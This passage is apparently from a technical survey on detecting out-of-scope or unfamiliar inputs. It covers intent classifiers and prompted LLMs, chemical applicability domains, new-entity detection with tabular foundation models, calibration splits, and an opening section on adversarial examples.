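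| Three subjects | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 95.7% | 87.9% | 667 ms |

Neither study included LOF, so the table shows the performance of small, fast models rather than that of the best anomaly detector. LOF would probably be fast too, because the 15,000 training requests in CLINC150, with 384 features each, take up only 23 megabytes.

On CLINC150, the prompted model caught far more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also rejected more supported ones. The F1 scores that Rodrigues and Vas report imply that it wrongly rejected about 158 of the 4,500 supported requests, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. They did not compare the two models at the same false-alarm rate, and RoBERTa would have caught more out-of-scope requests if it had been set to reject more readily.

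Whether RoBERTa or Haiku makes fewer errors depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. They make up 18% of this test set, on which overall accuracy was 89.1% for RoBERTa and 88.5% for Haiku. The two models would make the same number of errors if about 20% of requests were out of scope. If only 2% of 10,000 requests are out of scope, RoBERTa makes about 480 errors and Haiku about 1,090. A bank might still prefer Haiku if carrying out the wrong action is much worse than asking the customer to rephrase, but most of Haiku's errors on supported requests were wrong intents rather than rejections.

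Prompted models also do poorly on some topics. Both prompted models in the three-subject test rejected fewer than half of the 128 questions about machine learning, while WideMLP rejected 94%.

The clearest advantage of large language models such as Haiku is that they need no retraining when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 intents and tested it on 75 others. RoBERTa got none right because it had no outputs for the new intents, while Haiku, given only the new list, got 93.9% right. An anomaly detector fitted to requests from the first 75 intents might at least have withheld RoBERTa's wrong answers.

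Haiku cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests, which many businesses could afford. Its delay may matter more, since Rodrigues and Vas put the limit for a natural conversation at half a second. Larger models can cost much more. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than a comparable embedding model across a range of text tasks, at 1,431 times the cost.

If a language model already writes the replies, the developer can put the limits of the job in its instructions instead of making a separate call. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave models 21 such jobs and then asked them 3,351 unrelated exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.9% of them, GPT-5 98.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 95.1%, and all three still accepted at least 94% of the requests that belonged to the job. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 7.9% of the unrelated questions. Open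 models refused anywhere from almost none to almost all of them, and many that refused the plain questions answered them when the researchers disguised them as part of the job. A developer therefore has to test the particular model, and test again after switching models.

### Sending only the doubtful requests to a language model

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. A small classifier predicts an intent, and an anomaly score measures how poorly a set of typical training requests can reconstruct the new one. If the score is low, the system uses the classifier's prediction. Otherwise, a language model chooses among the three most probable intents and "out of scope".

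They tested this on 6,492 real requests to a deployed system. Sending a moderate share of the requests to a fine-tuned language model gave an F1 score of 85.7%, slightly better than the 85.0% from sending all of them. With the same model before fine-tuning, the score fell from 83.1% to 74.8% as they sent it more requests, so the small classifier was often more accurate. If a fifth of requests went to a model as slow as Haiku, the average delay would be about 200 milliseconds, although each request sent to that model would still take a full second.

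The language model can correct only requests whose anomaly scores are high enough to reach it. On three public datasets, between 70% and 98% of out-of-scope requests reached it, depending on the dataset and the threshold, and the rest kept a wrong intent. The language model also misjudged some of the requests it received. When it handled all of the deployed system's requests, it caught 70% of the out-of-scope ones, and about half of the requests it rejected were ones the system could have handled.

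## Molecules unlike those a chemical model was trained on

Chemists often want to know whether a molecule is toxic, or how well it dissolves, before anyone has tested or even made it. A *quantitative structure–activity relationship* (QSAR) model predicts such a property from the molecule's structure, after training on molecules with measured values. A training set may contain only a few hundred molecules, and new ones can differ from all of them. Developers therefore define an *applicability domain*, the region of chemical space in which they accept the model's predictions. A domain defined by similarity to the training molecules works as a novelty rejector.

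Research on these domains has tested the assumption behind most novelty rejectors that a model is more likely to be wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for validating QSAR models in 2004, the third of which is "a defined domain of applicability". The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) gives regulators guidance on applying the principles but doesn't prescribe a method for defining the domain. Under the framework, regulators should normally disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside the domain, unless they have a good reason to use it, such as needing a number when the experiment can't be run. For substances near the edge, the decision depends on other evidence, such as how well the model predicts similar substances. The second edition (2024) adds a form for reporting results that combine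 several predictions.

The OECD defines a model's applicability domain as the region where the model "makes predictions with a given reliability". Many methods instead measure how similar a molecule is to the training molecules, so they work only as well as that similarity predicts reliability.

### Ways to draw the boundary

Software first has to turn each molecule into numbers. These can be *descriptors*, which are properties such as molecular weight or solubility in fat, or a *fingerprint*, which is a list of ones and zeros showing which small fragments the molecule contains.

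The simplest domain is a box that accepts a molecule if every descriptor lies between its lowest and highest training values. But parts of the box may contain no training molecules. For example, if the training molecules are all either small and water-soluble or large and fat-soluble, the box also accepts large water-soluble molecules, even though the training set had none.

*Leverage* takes such relationships between descriptors into account:

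$$h(x)=x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$$

Here $x$ lists the molecule's descriptors after a leading 1, and $X$ has one such row of $p$ entries for each of the $n$ training molecules. The average leverage of the training molecules is $p/n$, and a common rule is to reject any molecule with leverage above $3p/n$. With 100 training molecules and one descriptor, $p = 2$ and the limit is 0.06. A molecule two standard deviations from the training average has a leverage of 0.05 and is inside the domain, while one three standard deviations away has a leverage of 0.10 and is outside.

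Unlike most novelty scores, leverage is directly related to error. In a linear regression whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction at $x$ is exactly $\sigma^2h(x)$. This leaves out bias, so the error far from the data can be much larger if the true relationship is curved. The formula also doesn't carry over to random forests or neural networks.

Other domains use distances to the training molecules. The usual measure for fingerprints is the *Tanimoto similarity*, the number of fragments two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. The cut-off depends on the fingerprint. *A Combined Chemoinformatics- and Machine Learning-Based Approach*, which looks for existing drugs that might treat prostate cancer, requires a similarity to the nearest training molecule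 of at least 0.80 with one fingerprint and at least 0.30 with another. *SbD4Skin by EosCloud*, a tool for predicting skin toxicity, measures the distance from the centre of the training data and sets the limit at the largest distance of any training molecule, so a single unusual training molecule can enlarge the whole domain.

Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, use a rule that adjusts to how spread out the training set is. They average a new molecule's distances to its three nearest training molecules, then compare the result, $\bar d$, with the same average for the training molecules themselves:

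$$z=\frac{\bar d-\text{mean}(\bar d_{\text{train}})}{\text{sd}(\bar d_{\text{train}})}$$

A molecule is outside the domain if $z$ is above about 1.64, a value that 5% of molecules would exceed if the averages followed a normal distribution. This rule uses one standard for the whole training set. LOF's local comparison could work better when a collection mixes tight series of near-identical molecules with scattered single ones.

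The choice of features can matter more than the choice of rule. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored the novelty of the same molecules using three fingerprints and a set of physicochemical descriptors. The correlation between two of these rankings averaged only 0.32. They also found that 80% of 31,561 marine natural products were more unusual, by the descriptors, than any training molecule for one of the tasks, although such molecules can look close to the training data by their fingerprints.

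### Does distance predict error?

*Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) compared *novelty measures* with *confidence measures* on ten public datasets of 186 to 7,747 molecules. The tasks included predicting whether a molecule causes mutations or crosses the blood–brain barrier. Klingspohn and colleagues trained six types of classifier, including random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. The seven novelty measures used only distances or angles to the five nearest training molecules. The confidence measures used the classifier's output, such as its class probability or the disagreement within an ensemble. The comparison did not include leverage or LOF.

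To judge a measure, they ordered the molecules from the most reliable prediction of one class to the most reliable prediction of the other, with the doubtful ones in the middle. They then calculated the AUROC for telling the two classes apart. The chance level is above 50%, because a good classifier still puts most molecules of the first class ahead even if the order within each predicted class is random. The table shows the results for a random forest that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations.

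| Order within each predicted class | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random | 79.7% |
| By average distance to the five nearest training molecules | 79% |
| By angle to the five nearest training molecules | 81% |
| By class probability | 87% |
| Perfect | 95.9% |

The class probability achieved almost half of the possible improvement over a random order, and the best novelty measure achieved roughly a tenth.

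The other classifiers gave the same result. For each of the six, every confidence measure had a better average rank over the ten datasets than every novelty measure. The classifier's class probability was the best measure or close to the best, and it beat a random order by a statistically significant margin on nine or ten datasets in nearly every case. The angle measure did so on four to seven datasets, depending on the classifier. The average Tanimoto distance to the five nearest neighbours did not beat a random order significantly with any classifier on any dataset.

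Klingspohn and colleagues explain that an unusual molecule can lie far on the correct side of the class boundary, while a familiar one can lie right on it, as in the earlier two-cloud example. The invented numbers below, for 1,000 molecules, illustrate how this affects a rejector.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 765, clearly within one class | 135, mostly near the boundary |
| Unfamiliar | 80, far from the data but on the correct side | 20, where scarce data left the boundary in the wrong place |

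The unfamiliar molecules have a higher error rate, 20% compared with 15%. But rejecting all 100 of them withholds 80 correct answers and raises accuracy only from 84.5% to 85.0%. If a confidence measure instead picks out 100 molecules with 45 wrong predictions, rejecting those raises accuracy to 87.8%. Novelty rejection of sleep recordings also withheld too many correct answers.

Real models can also get distant molecules right. In *A Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship for Human Plasma Protein Binding*, each of four domain rules placed one to three of the 42 test molecules outside the model's domain, but the model still predicted those molecules well. Statisticians call such cases good leverage points because they are far from the other data but still fit the line.

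The high number of dimensions may also have hurt the novelty measures, since most of the datasets used 166 features per molecule. But even a better distance measure would not use the class labels, which show where the boundary between classes is.

### When the test molecules are really new

Klingspohn and colleagues drew most of their test molecules at random from the same collections as the training molecules. Chemists tend to make molecules in series, by varying parts of a common core, so a random split leaves close relatives of many test molecules in the training set. The test set then contains little novelty for a novelty measure to detect, which gives confidence measures an advantage they might not have in practice.

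Hosni and colleagues show how large this difference can be by comparing random test sets with sets of molecules that were published later or belonged to different structural clusters. ChEMBL is a public database of molecules and their biological activity, and Tox21 is a collection of toxicity tests. The last column gives ranges because the result depends on the accuracy measure and the test set.

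| Data | New molecules chosen by | Outside the domain, random test | Outside the domain, new molecules | Datasets with worse predictions outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL, classification | date | 5–11% | 57–96% | 67–83% |
| Tox21, classification | date | 1–3% | 2–4% | 25–100% |
| ChEMBL, numerical values | cluster | 0–16% | 0–90% | 85–100% |

On the ChEMBL classification tasks, few molecules in a random test set fall outside the domain, but most of the later molecules do. On Tox21, the share outside the domain changes little, partly because the training molecules are so varied that large distances count as normal.

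Even when a larger share of molecules is unfamiliar, novelty rejection is worthwhile only if the error rate among them is well above that among familiar ones. If 60% of the molecules in the invented example were unfamiliar and the error rates stayed the same, rejecting them all would raise accuracy only from 82% to 85%.

Hosni and colleagues found that models often do worse outside the domain, though many of the differences could be chance. They measured classifiers' accuracy as balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two classes, which is 50% for guessing. Across the ChEMBL and Tox21 tests by date, it exceeded 50% in 76% of cases inside the domain and 46% of cases outside. The differences were statistically significant for 17% to 50% of the ChEMBL classification datasets, depending on the measure, and for none of the Tox21 datasets, where only 4 to 20 molecules fell outside the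 domain. On about 22,000 molecules from the agricultural company Syngenta, a model of fat solubility did worse outside the domain on every measure and at all four test dates. More than half of those differences were significant after correction for the number of tests.

These tests used Tanimoto distances to the nearest neighbours. In Klingspohn and colleagues' study, a similar measure never did better than a random order. The contrast suggests that random splits understate the value of distance, but only tentatively, because the two studies used different fingerprints and addressed different questions.

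### Can confidence be trusted at the edge?

Confidence remains the better guide only if it falls when the model becomes less accurate, and Hosni and colleagues also tested whether it does. For numerical properties, their system gives a range that should contain the true value 68% of the time. On the Syngenta solubility data, the ranges reached that level at two of the four test dates for molecules inside the domain, and at none for molecules outside it. For the ChEMBL classifiers, however, accuracy suffered more consistently than the quality of the probabilities did. A classifier that is less accurate on new molecules can still reject its own errors if its probabilities reflect that uncertainty.

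In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, confidence failed completely. A common way to test a chemical model is to group molecules by *scaffold*, the framework of rings and linkers at their core, and hold out whole groups. The researchers made this harder by holding out the groups that were most remote from the rest and had the fewest close neighbours. Across six tasks, including solubility, liver injury and intestinal absorption, the median increase in error was 87% compared with an ordinary scaffold split of the same size.

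The worst case was a small neural network that predicted whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier. Its AUROC fell from 88% to 41%, so it tended to rank molecules that cross below those that don't. From the least to the most remote fifth of the molecules, the share that cross fell from 65% to 14%, while the average predicted probability of crossing rose from 71% to 91%. For the average to be that high, the network must have predicted "crosses" for at least 82% of the most remote group. Since only 14% do cross, at least 68% of its predictions for that group were wrong.

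A confidence-based rejector would have kept most of those answers, because the network assigned them higher confidence, as the mortality models did with corrupted records. A distance-based rejector would have withheld them first. The failure depended on the model, since a larger network that represents the molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds scored 66% on the same split. That was well below its 89% on the ordinary split, but not worse than chance.

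A model's lower uncertainty about new molecules can also be justified. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tests whether a network's own uncertainty can detect molecules with new scaffolds. The AUROC was 60.3% on a dataset for the enzyme CDK2 but 44.5% on one for the enzyme BACE, which means that on BACE the network was usually more uncertain about the familiar molecules. The BACE training data contained series of closely related molecules with very different potencies, so uncertainty about further members of those series was justified. Those members are the familiar-but-difficult case in the table of 1,000 molecules. The molecules with new scaffolds belonged to more uniform families.

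### Combining distance with confidence

These split-based results don't overturn Klingspohn and colleagues' ranking, because none of them directly compares distance with confidence as a way to find errors. But they show that the ranking may not hold for every model once the molecules change. *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2025) strengthens the case for novelty measures. Its "unfamiliarity" score is based on reconstruction, like an autoencoder's, but the same model also predicts the molecule's activity. Across more than 30 datasets, the score reliably predicted how well the classifier performed.

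Parrondo, Lanini and Rodriguez Perez (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Molecular Machine Learning for Property Predictions under Data Shifts*, found that a developer may be able to combine distance to the training molecules with the model's own outputs, such as the predicted value and its variance. They trained a second model to predict the first model's error from both. The combination gave better estimates of uncertainty and continued to work under several kinds of shift. Such an error model is a dependent rejector, and training it requires examples of the first model's errors, preferably on molecules as unfamiliar as those it will later be used on.

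A developer can also measure the link between distance and error directly. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures*, a review, describes grouping test molecules by their distance from the training set and checking the model's performance in each group. If performance barely changes with distance, a distance threshold will mostly withhold correct answers. If it drops sharply, the developer can use the drop to decide where to put the threshold and which molecules to test next in the laboratory. The developer must repeat the check for each property. *Assessing the Generalizability of Machine Learning and Physics-Based Methods with DNA-Encoded Libraries* reports that, in a competition to predict which molecules bind to three proteins, performance fell as molecules became less like the training data, but by different amounts for each protein.

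Rejecting every unfamiliar molecule would also hinder drug discovery, since chemists are often looking for new kinds of molecule. The developers of the unfamiliarity score used it to help choose molecules for laboratory tests against two proteins. They found seven active compounds with limited similarity to the training molecules, which a strict similarity threshold might have excluded.

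## New sellers and new product categories in an online marketplace

An online marketplace can use a classifier to sort listings into product categories. Suppose a new seller lists running shoes, with prices, wording and delivery terms unlike those of any seller in the training data. The correct category, "shoes", is one the classifier can return, so the site should accept that answer. If someone lists a drone and the training data contain no drones, every category the classifier can return is wrong, and a rejector should withhold the answer. Both listings are far from the training data, so a rejector that measures only distance may well reject both.

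In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) use an online marketplace to illustrate a problem they call *open-entity* OOD detection. An entity is the source that a group of rows belongs to, such as a seller, a patient or a hospital. The rejector has to accept known classes from new entities and still catch unknown classes. They tested their methods on tables about other subjects, including hand gestures, forest cover and dementia, so the results don't show how well the methods would work on real listings.

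The new seller is an example of *covariate shift*, as were the blurred photographs of dogs in the image tests. The distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the relation between inputs and labels, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. The drone is an example of *semantic shift*, because it belongs to a class that was absent from training. A new seller can also bring a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, which Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) call *concept shift* in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*. If a British seller lists underwear as "pants", for example, a classifier trained on American listings may put it under trousers. An anomaly score is little help here, because the listing looks familiar.

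### Classifiers that take their training data as input

Wu and colleagues studied *tabular foundation models*, which are recent classifiers for data in rows and columns. Unlike a conventional classifier, which has to be fitted to each company's data, a tabular foundation model has already learned from a huge number of other tables. The marketplace gives it labelled listings, called the *context*, along with the new listings, and the model returns class probabilities for the new ones without changing its parameters. To add a category, the marketplace only has to add labelled examples to the context.

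The best-known of these models is TabPFN. Its developers generated millions of artificial datasets, each from a different random process, and trained a neural network to predict some of the labels in each dataset from the others. For a new input $x$ and a context $C$, the network approximates

$$p(y\mid x,C)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid C)\,d\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a process that could have produced the data. The prediction is an average over all such processes, weighted by how probable each is given the context. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that the labelled and unlabelled rows of each training dataset normally come from the same process. The network therefore expects new rows to follow the same distribution as the context, which the listings of a new seller may not do.

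The amount of data these models can handle has grown quickly. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the first version of TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows, version 2 10,000, and the current version a million. Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests on version 2.

As with other classifiers, a rejector can use the model's largest class probability or the distance between a new row and the rows in the context. It can measure that distance on the table's own columns or on the *embedding*, the model's internal representation of each row. Only measuring distance on the table's own columns gives a separated rejector.

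### Why a new seller can look like a new category

The usual way of testing a detector hides this problem because it splits listings at random. Most sellers then have listings in both the context and the test set, so the "ordinary" test listings come from familiar sellers. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on six tasks from BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets described in *Beyond IID* (2026). They kept the unknown-class rows the same and replaced the ordinary test rows with rows from entities absent from the context. AUROC fell for all eight detectors, with losses ranging from 5.2 percentage points for the isolation forest to 15.8 for the Mahalanobis distance on TabPFN's embedding.

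On the hand-gesture table, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 on known classes from familiar entities, 0.51 on known classes from new entities, and 0.76 on the unknown class. A rejector with a confidence threshold of 0.6 would therefore reject more than half of the known-class rows from new entities, which it should accept, and fewer than half of the unknown-class rows.

Wu and colleagues explain the drop from 0.98 to 0.51 with a simplified model of how these networks predict. Let $w_y(x)$ be the total similarity of a new row to the context rows of class $y$. With $K$ classes that are equally probable beforehand, the model gives

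$$p(y\mid x,C)=\frac{a_0/K+w_y(x)}{a_0+\sum_j w_j(x)},$$

where $a_0$ sets how much evidence it takes to move away from equal probabilities. Suppose the classes are shoes and bags, and $a_0=1$. A listing with a similarity of 9 to the labelled shoes and 0 to the bags gets a probability of 9.5/10, or 95%, for shoes. If a new seller's shoes have a similarity of only 0.1 to the labelled ones, the probability falls to 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. A drone that is just as far from everything also gets about 55%. The ReLU networks in the intensive-care tests did the opposite and became more confident far from the data.

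The simplified model doesn't explain why the unknown class got a confidence of 0.76. On three other tables, TabPFN was even more confident about rows far from the context. A likely reason is that TabPFN ignores features that don't help separate the known classes, as the network trained on cats and trucks did when it was shown dogs. In one case, confidence detected the unknown class with an AUROC of 17.7%, while a distance computed on the table's own columns reached 86.7%.

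Distances rise for new entities as well as for unknown classes, which makes the two harder to tell apart. With the same context and unknown-class rows, LOF's AUROC fell by 10.0 points when the ordinary rows came from new entities. The AUROC fell by 7.3 points for the average distance to the nearest neighbours, and by 15.7 and 20.3 points for the two scores based on embeddings.

Conventional classifiers may be safer here than tabular foundation models if the rejector relies on confidence. On new entities, the AUROC of the confidence score fell by 8.5 to 9.2 points across three tabular foundation models, compared with 5.1 points for CatBoost, which is based on decision trees, and 2.1 for TabM, a neural network trained on each table. TabPFN v2 also performed poorly on unfamiliar classes in an earlier test that didn't require new entities. Cheng and colleagues left out one class at a time on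 four datasets, and the model's AUROC for recognizing the missing class was only 51% to 67%.

### Treating past sellers as new ones

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD), estimates how new sellers' listings should score by temporarily removing existing sellers from the context. Suppose the context has 1,000 listings from 50 sellers. CCD divides the sellers into five groups of ten, removes each group in turn, and scores its listings against those of the other 40 sellers. Every listing is then scored much as if its seller had just joined. CCD requires no retraining because removing a seller only means leaving that seller's rows out of the input.

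CCD also does this with five random groups of *listings*. Most sellers then still have other listings in the context, so these results show how familiar sellers score.

For each listing, CCD computes the model's confidence and three distances:

- the average distance to the ten nearest context rows, using all columns
- the same distance using only the combinations of columns that best separate the known classes
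- the Mahalanobis distance in the model's embedding.

The second distance can ignore a seller's habits, such as unusual delivery terms, if they are unrelated to the category. But it also misses a new category that differs from the known ones only in the ignored columns, so CCD also uses the first distance.

The next step puts the scores on a common scale. If $\hat F$ is the share of held-out sellers' listings with a distance no greater than a given value, CCD converts a distance $d$ to

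$$u=\Phi^{-1}(\hat F(d)),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. Suppose a new seller's shoes are farther away than 98% of familiar sellers' listings, but only farther than 60% of held-out sellers' listings. Their score is then about 0.25, which is ordinary for a new seller. A drone that is farther away than 97.5% of the held-out sellers' listings gets 1.96.

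CCD gives less weight to distances that tend to be larger or smaller for new sellers than for familiar ones. The weight is proportional to $1-2|\hat S-\tfrac12|$, where $\hat S$ is the probability that a held-out seller's listing has a larger distance than a familiar seller's. A distance with $\hat S=0.5$ gets full weight, and one with $\hat S=0.8$ gets 40% as much. The combined distance score $v$ is the weighted sum of the distances, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on held-out sellers.

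Finally, CCD adds the confidence score $u_c$, which is on the same scale and is high when confidence is low:

$$s(x)=\frac{v(x)+a\,u_c(x)}{1+a}.$$

The weight $a$ is the share of held-out sellers' listings on which the model's confidence is still above 0.9. Suppose that share is 25%. If the drone has $v=2$ but the model is misleadingly confident about it, with $u_c=-1$, its final score is $(2-0.25)/1.25=1.4$. New shoes with $v=0.3$ and $u_c=0.2$ score 0.28. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, the distances get at least half of the total weight. A listing's score doesn't depend on which others arrive with it, so the site can screen each listing as it comes in.

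### Results on 14 tables

Wu and colleagues assembled NEO-Tab, a set of 14 tables in which all test rows come from new entities or later periods. The unknown class in each table is the smallest one with at least 30 rows. The table below gives three figures for some of the 17 detectors: the average AUROC, the average when ordinary rows came from a random split instead, and the lowest AUROC on any one table with new entities.

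| Detector | New entities | Random split | Lowest on one table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low TabPFN confidence | 56.6% | 67.6% | 13.1% |
| LOF | 66.5% | 74.0% | 31.3% |
| One-class support vector machine | 69.6% | 69.4% | 45.5% |
| Isolation forest | 70.5% | 71.3% | 41.4% |
| Mahalanobis on embedding | 73.6% | 85.6% | 50.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, tuned | 74.4% | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| CCD | 81.8% | 86.5% | 48.8% |

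A random split would have led an engineer to prefer LOF to the isolation forest, although LOF is worse on new entities. It would also have made the Mahalanobis distance look almost as good as CCD.

Wu and colleagues mainly compared CCD with a nearest-neighbour score. They had tuned the number of neighbours so that this score reacted as little as possible to new entities. CCD was 7.4 points better on average and did better on 12 of the 14 tables. It was also 6.9 points ahead of TabPFN's own outlier detector, but that difference was not statistically significant. CCD also outperformed the tuned nearest-neighbour score with two other tabular foundation models.

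The 81.8% depends on which class is missing. When the second-smallest class was the unknown one, CCD's average fell to 68.9%, against 64.1% for the tuned nearest-neighbour score. CCD was also no better than chance on its worst table. At a threshold that correctly classifies 95% of either the ordinary rows or the unknown-class rows, it still got about half of the other group wrong on average. Li and colleagues argue that combining confidence with feature distance doesn't fix the basic problem they see in each, and CCD's results are compatible with that. The combination helps when at least one of the scores responds to the new class, but there is no reason to expect it to help otherwise.

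It is also unclear how much of CCD's gain comes from holding out whole sellers. Converting a single distance to a new scale doesn't change the order of the listings, so that distance's AUROC stays the same. The conversion can raise AUROC only by changing how the scores combine. Removing the confidence score lowered CCD's average by 3.3 points, and weighting the distances equally lowered it by 0.7, but Wu and colleagues did not report a version that combines the same scores using familiar sellers as the reference. Holding out sellers more clearly helps in setting the threshold.

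### Splitting calibration data by seller, hospital or period

Suppose that anomaly scores average 0 for familiar sellers' listings, 1 for new sellers' listings and 3 for listings in new categories, and that each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 rejects 5% of familiar sellers' listings and 26% of new sellers' listings. If the site calibrates on held-out sellers instead, the threshold rises to 2.64 and the false-alarm rate for new sellers falls to 5%, but the rejector catches only 64% of listings in new categories, down from 91%.

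The calibration data should therefore be new to the rejector in the same way that future inputs will be. A marketplace that expects new sellers should hold out whole sellers. A hospital that will use a model on its own future patients should hold out patients, while a company that sells the model to other hospitals should hold out whole hospitals. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends defining these groups before splitting the data, and notes that the correct split depends on the intended use. In an example from *Beyond IID*, an investigator looking for fraud among past card payments can test a model on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to block fraudulent payments as they happen has to test it on later ones.

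The wrong train-test split can make a hard task look trivial. In one BeyondArena task, the model has to predict whether a molecule smells of musk, and each molecule has several rows. With a random split, nearly all the models tested had zero error, presumably because they could recognize the molecules.

A marketplace could fit the rejector to older sellers and calibrate it on those who joined most recently. This keeps each seller's listings together, as splitting by seller does, and accounts for changes over time, as splitting by period does. The marketplace can also hold out product categories, but only to test how many new categories the rejector catches. Including them in the calibration data as ordinary listings would lead the rejector to accept them.

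As with LOF, the calibration data must be separate from the data that define what is familiar. *SECURE-AI* (2026) used the same validation recordings to build a Mahalanobis reference for a cough detector and to choose a threshold of 39.5. Real coughs had an average distance of 30.8 in those recordings but 44.7 in new ones, so the threshold rejected many real coughs, and the F1 score fell from 82.0% to 34.3%.

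If the system makes repeated decisions about one person or event, the threshold should account for that too. *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control* (2026) tests for drunk riding throughout a ride. It sets the threshold using the highest score from each of a set of sober rides, so the false-alarm limit applies to a whole ride rather than to each moment. With 19 sober rides and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the highest of those 19 scores.

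Calibrating on whole groups requires many groups, no matter how many rows each one has. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines a method that gives prediction ranges for a new group. To reach 90% coverage with $K$ calibration groups, the method has to aim for $0.9+0.9/K$. If the groups are hospitals, that target is 91.8% with 50 hospitals and 99% with ten. With fewer than nine, it exceeds 100%, so the method can't give a useful range. A rejector with the same correction and only ten calibration hospitals would accept almost everything.

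### When new groups differ from old ones

CCD's reference is valid only if the groups are exchangeable, and Wu and colleagues assume that the sellers in the context and the new sellers are independent draws from the same population. If the marketplace opens in another country, its new sellers may differ from the old ones far more than the old ones differ from one another, and CCD will reject too many of their listings. For data ordered in time, CCD treats five consecutive periods as the groups. This works poorly if prices or products change steadily in one direction.

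Calibrating separately for different types of record doesn't solve this. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) sets separate limits for patients with and without a certain measurement. This corrects for differences between the two types of record, but not between the calibration hospitals and the new one.

An organization can check the assumption by measuring false alarms on later data known to be ordinary. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) does this for a particle detector at CERN, using calibration and test data collected weeks apart. A marketplace could have staff label a random sample of new sellers' listings every month and count how many of those in known categories the rejector turned away. The first few labelled listings from a seller could also help screen that seller's later ones, as *Generalized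 Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* proposes for new groups in general.

If the site can wait for a batch of new listings, it can use them without labels. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Shift*, train a detector to separate new classes from known ones while the known classes are also changing. The detector has to flag few of the training rows, which discourages it from flagging new listings that resemble them. In tests on images and Amazon product reviews, it did better than existing methods. The method assumes that every new listing in a known category is of a kind that could have occurred in the training data, and that some classifier in the chosen family can separate the new category from the known ones. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that without such assumptions, no method can guarantee results better than chance, even with the unlabelled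 batch.

Accepting new sellers also makes sense only if the classifier remains accurate on their listings. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on people from a different region or income group, or with a different mix of outcomes. The models' AUROC on the prediction task fell by 0.3 to 6.0 points. The losses were smallest when the models used labelled examples from the rest of the country to predict whether people in the American South would vote, so there was little reason to reject Southerners as a group.

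Nguyen and colleagues propose an alarm for shifts that reduce accuracy. Their method briefly retrains the last part of a tabular foundation model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while still getting a set of labelled examples right. On a familiar batch, these two goals conflict, so the error on the labelled examples stays high. On a batch where the model's predictions are uncertain, the goals conflict less and the error is lower. The alarm sounds if the error is lower than it was for nearly all of a set of familiar batches. On 14 datasets, the method matched or outperformed 15 existing methods at detecting harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones.

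The limit on its false alarms again holds only if the familiar and new batches are exchangeable, so a marketplace that expects new sellers would have to calibrate it on batches from held-out sellers. The alarm also applies to a whole batch and doesn't identify which item is unfamiliar, such as a drone among shoes.

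## Inputs altered on purpose to deceive a classifier

A seller could alter the photograph of a banned product so that a marketplace's classifier puts it in a permitted category. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice. According to *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2020), the first such attacks, in 2004, targeted simple linear classifiers, and later work showed that deep neural networks have the same weakness.

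In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a small network classified 89.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A simple attack that changed the brightness values by at most 8 steps out of 255 reduced its accuracy to 14.5%, and a stronger attack with the same limit reduced it to less than 1%.

Random noise does much less harm than a deliberate change of the same size. Suppose slightly changing any one of a photograph's 3,072 brightness values moves a class score by 0.001, up or down. If all the values are changed in random directions, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.055. If an attacker chooses every change to lower the score, it falls by about 3.1. Both altered photographs are equally far from the original, so a detector that compares raw pixels will probably give them similar anomaly scores.

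### Why a rejector might catch them, and why it might not

A detector that scores a network's internal features has a better chance of catching deliberately altered inputs, because an attack designed only to change the classifier's answer may produce features unlike those of any training picture, which a novelty rejector can detect.

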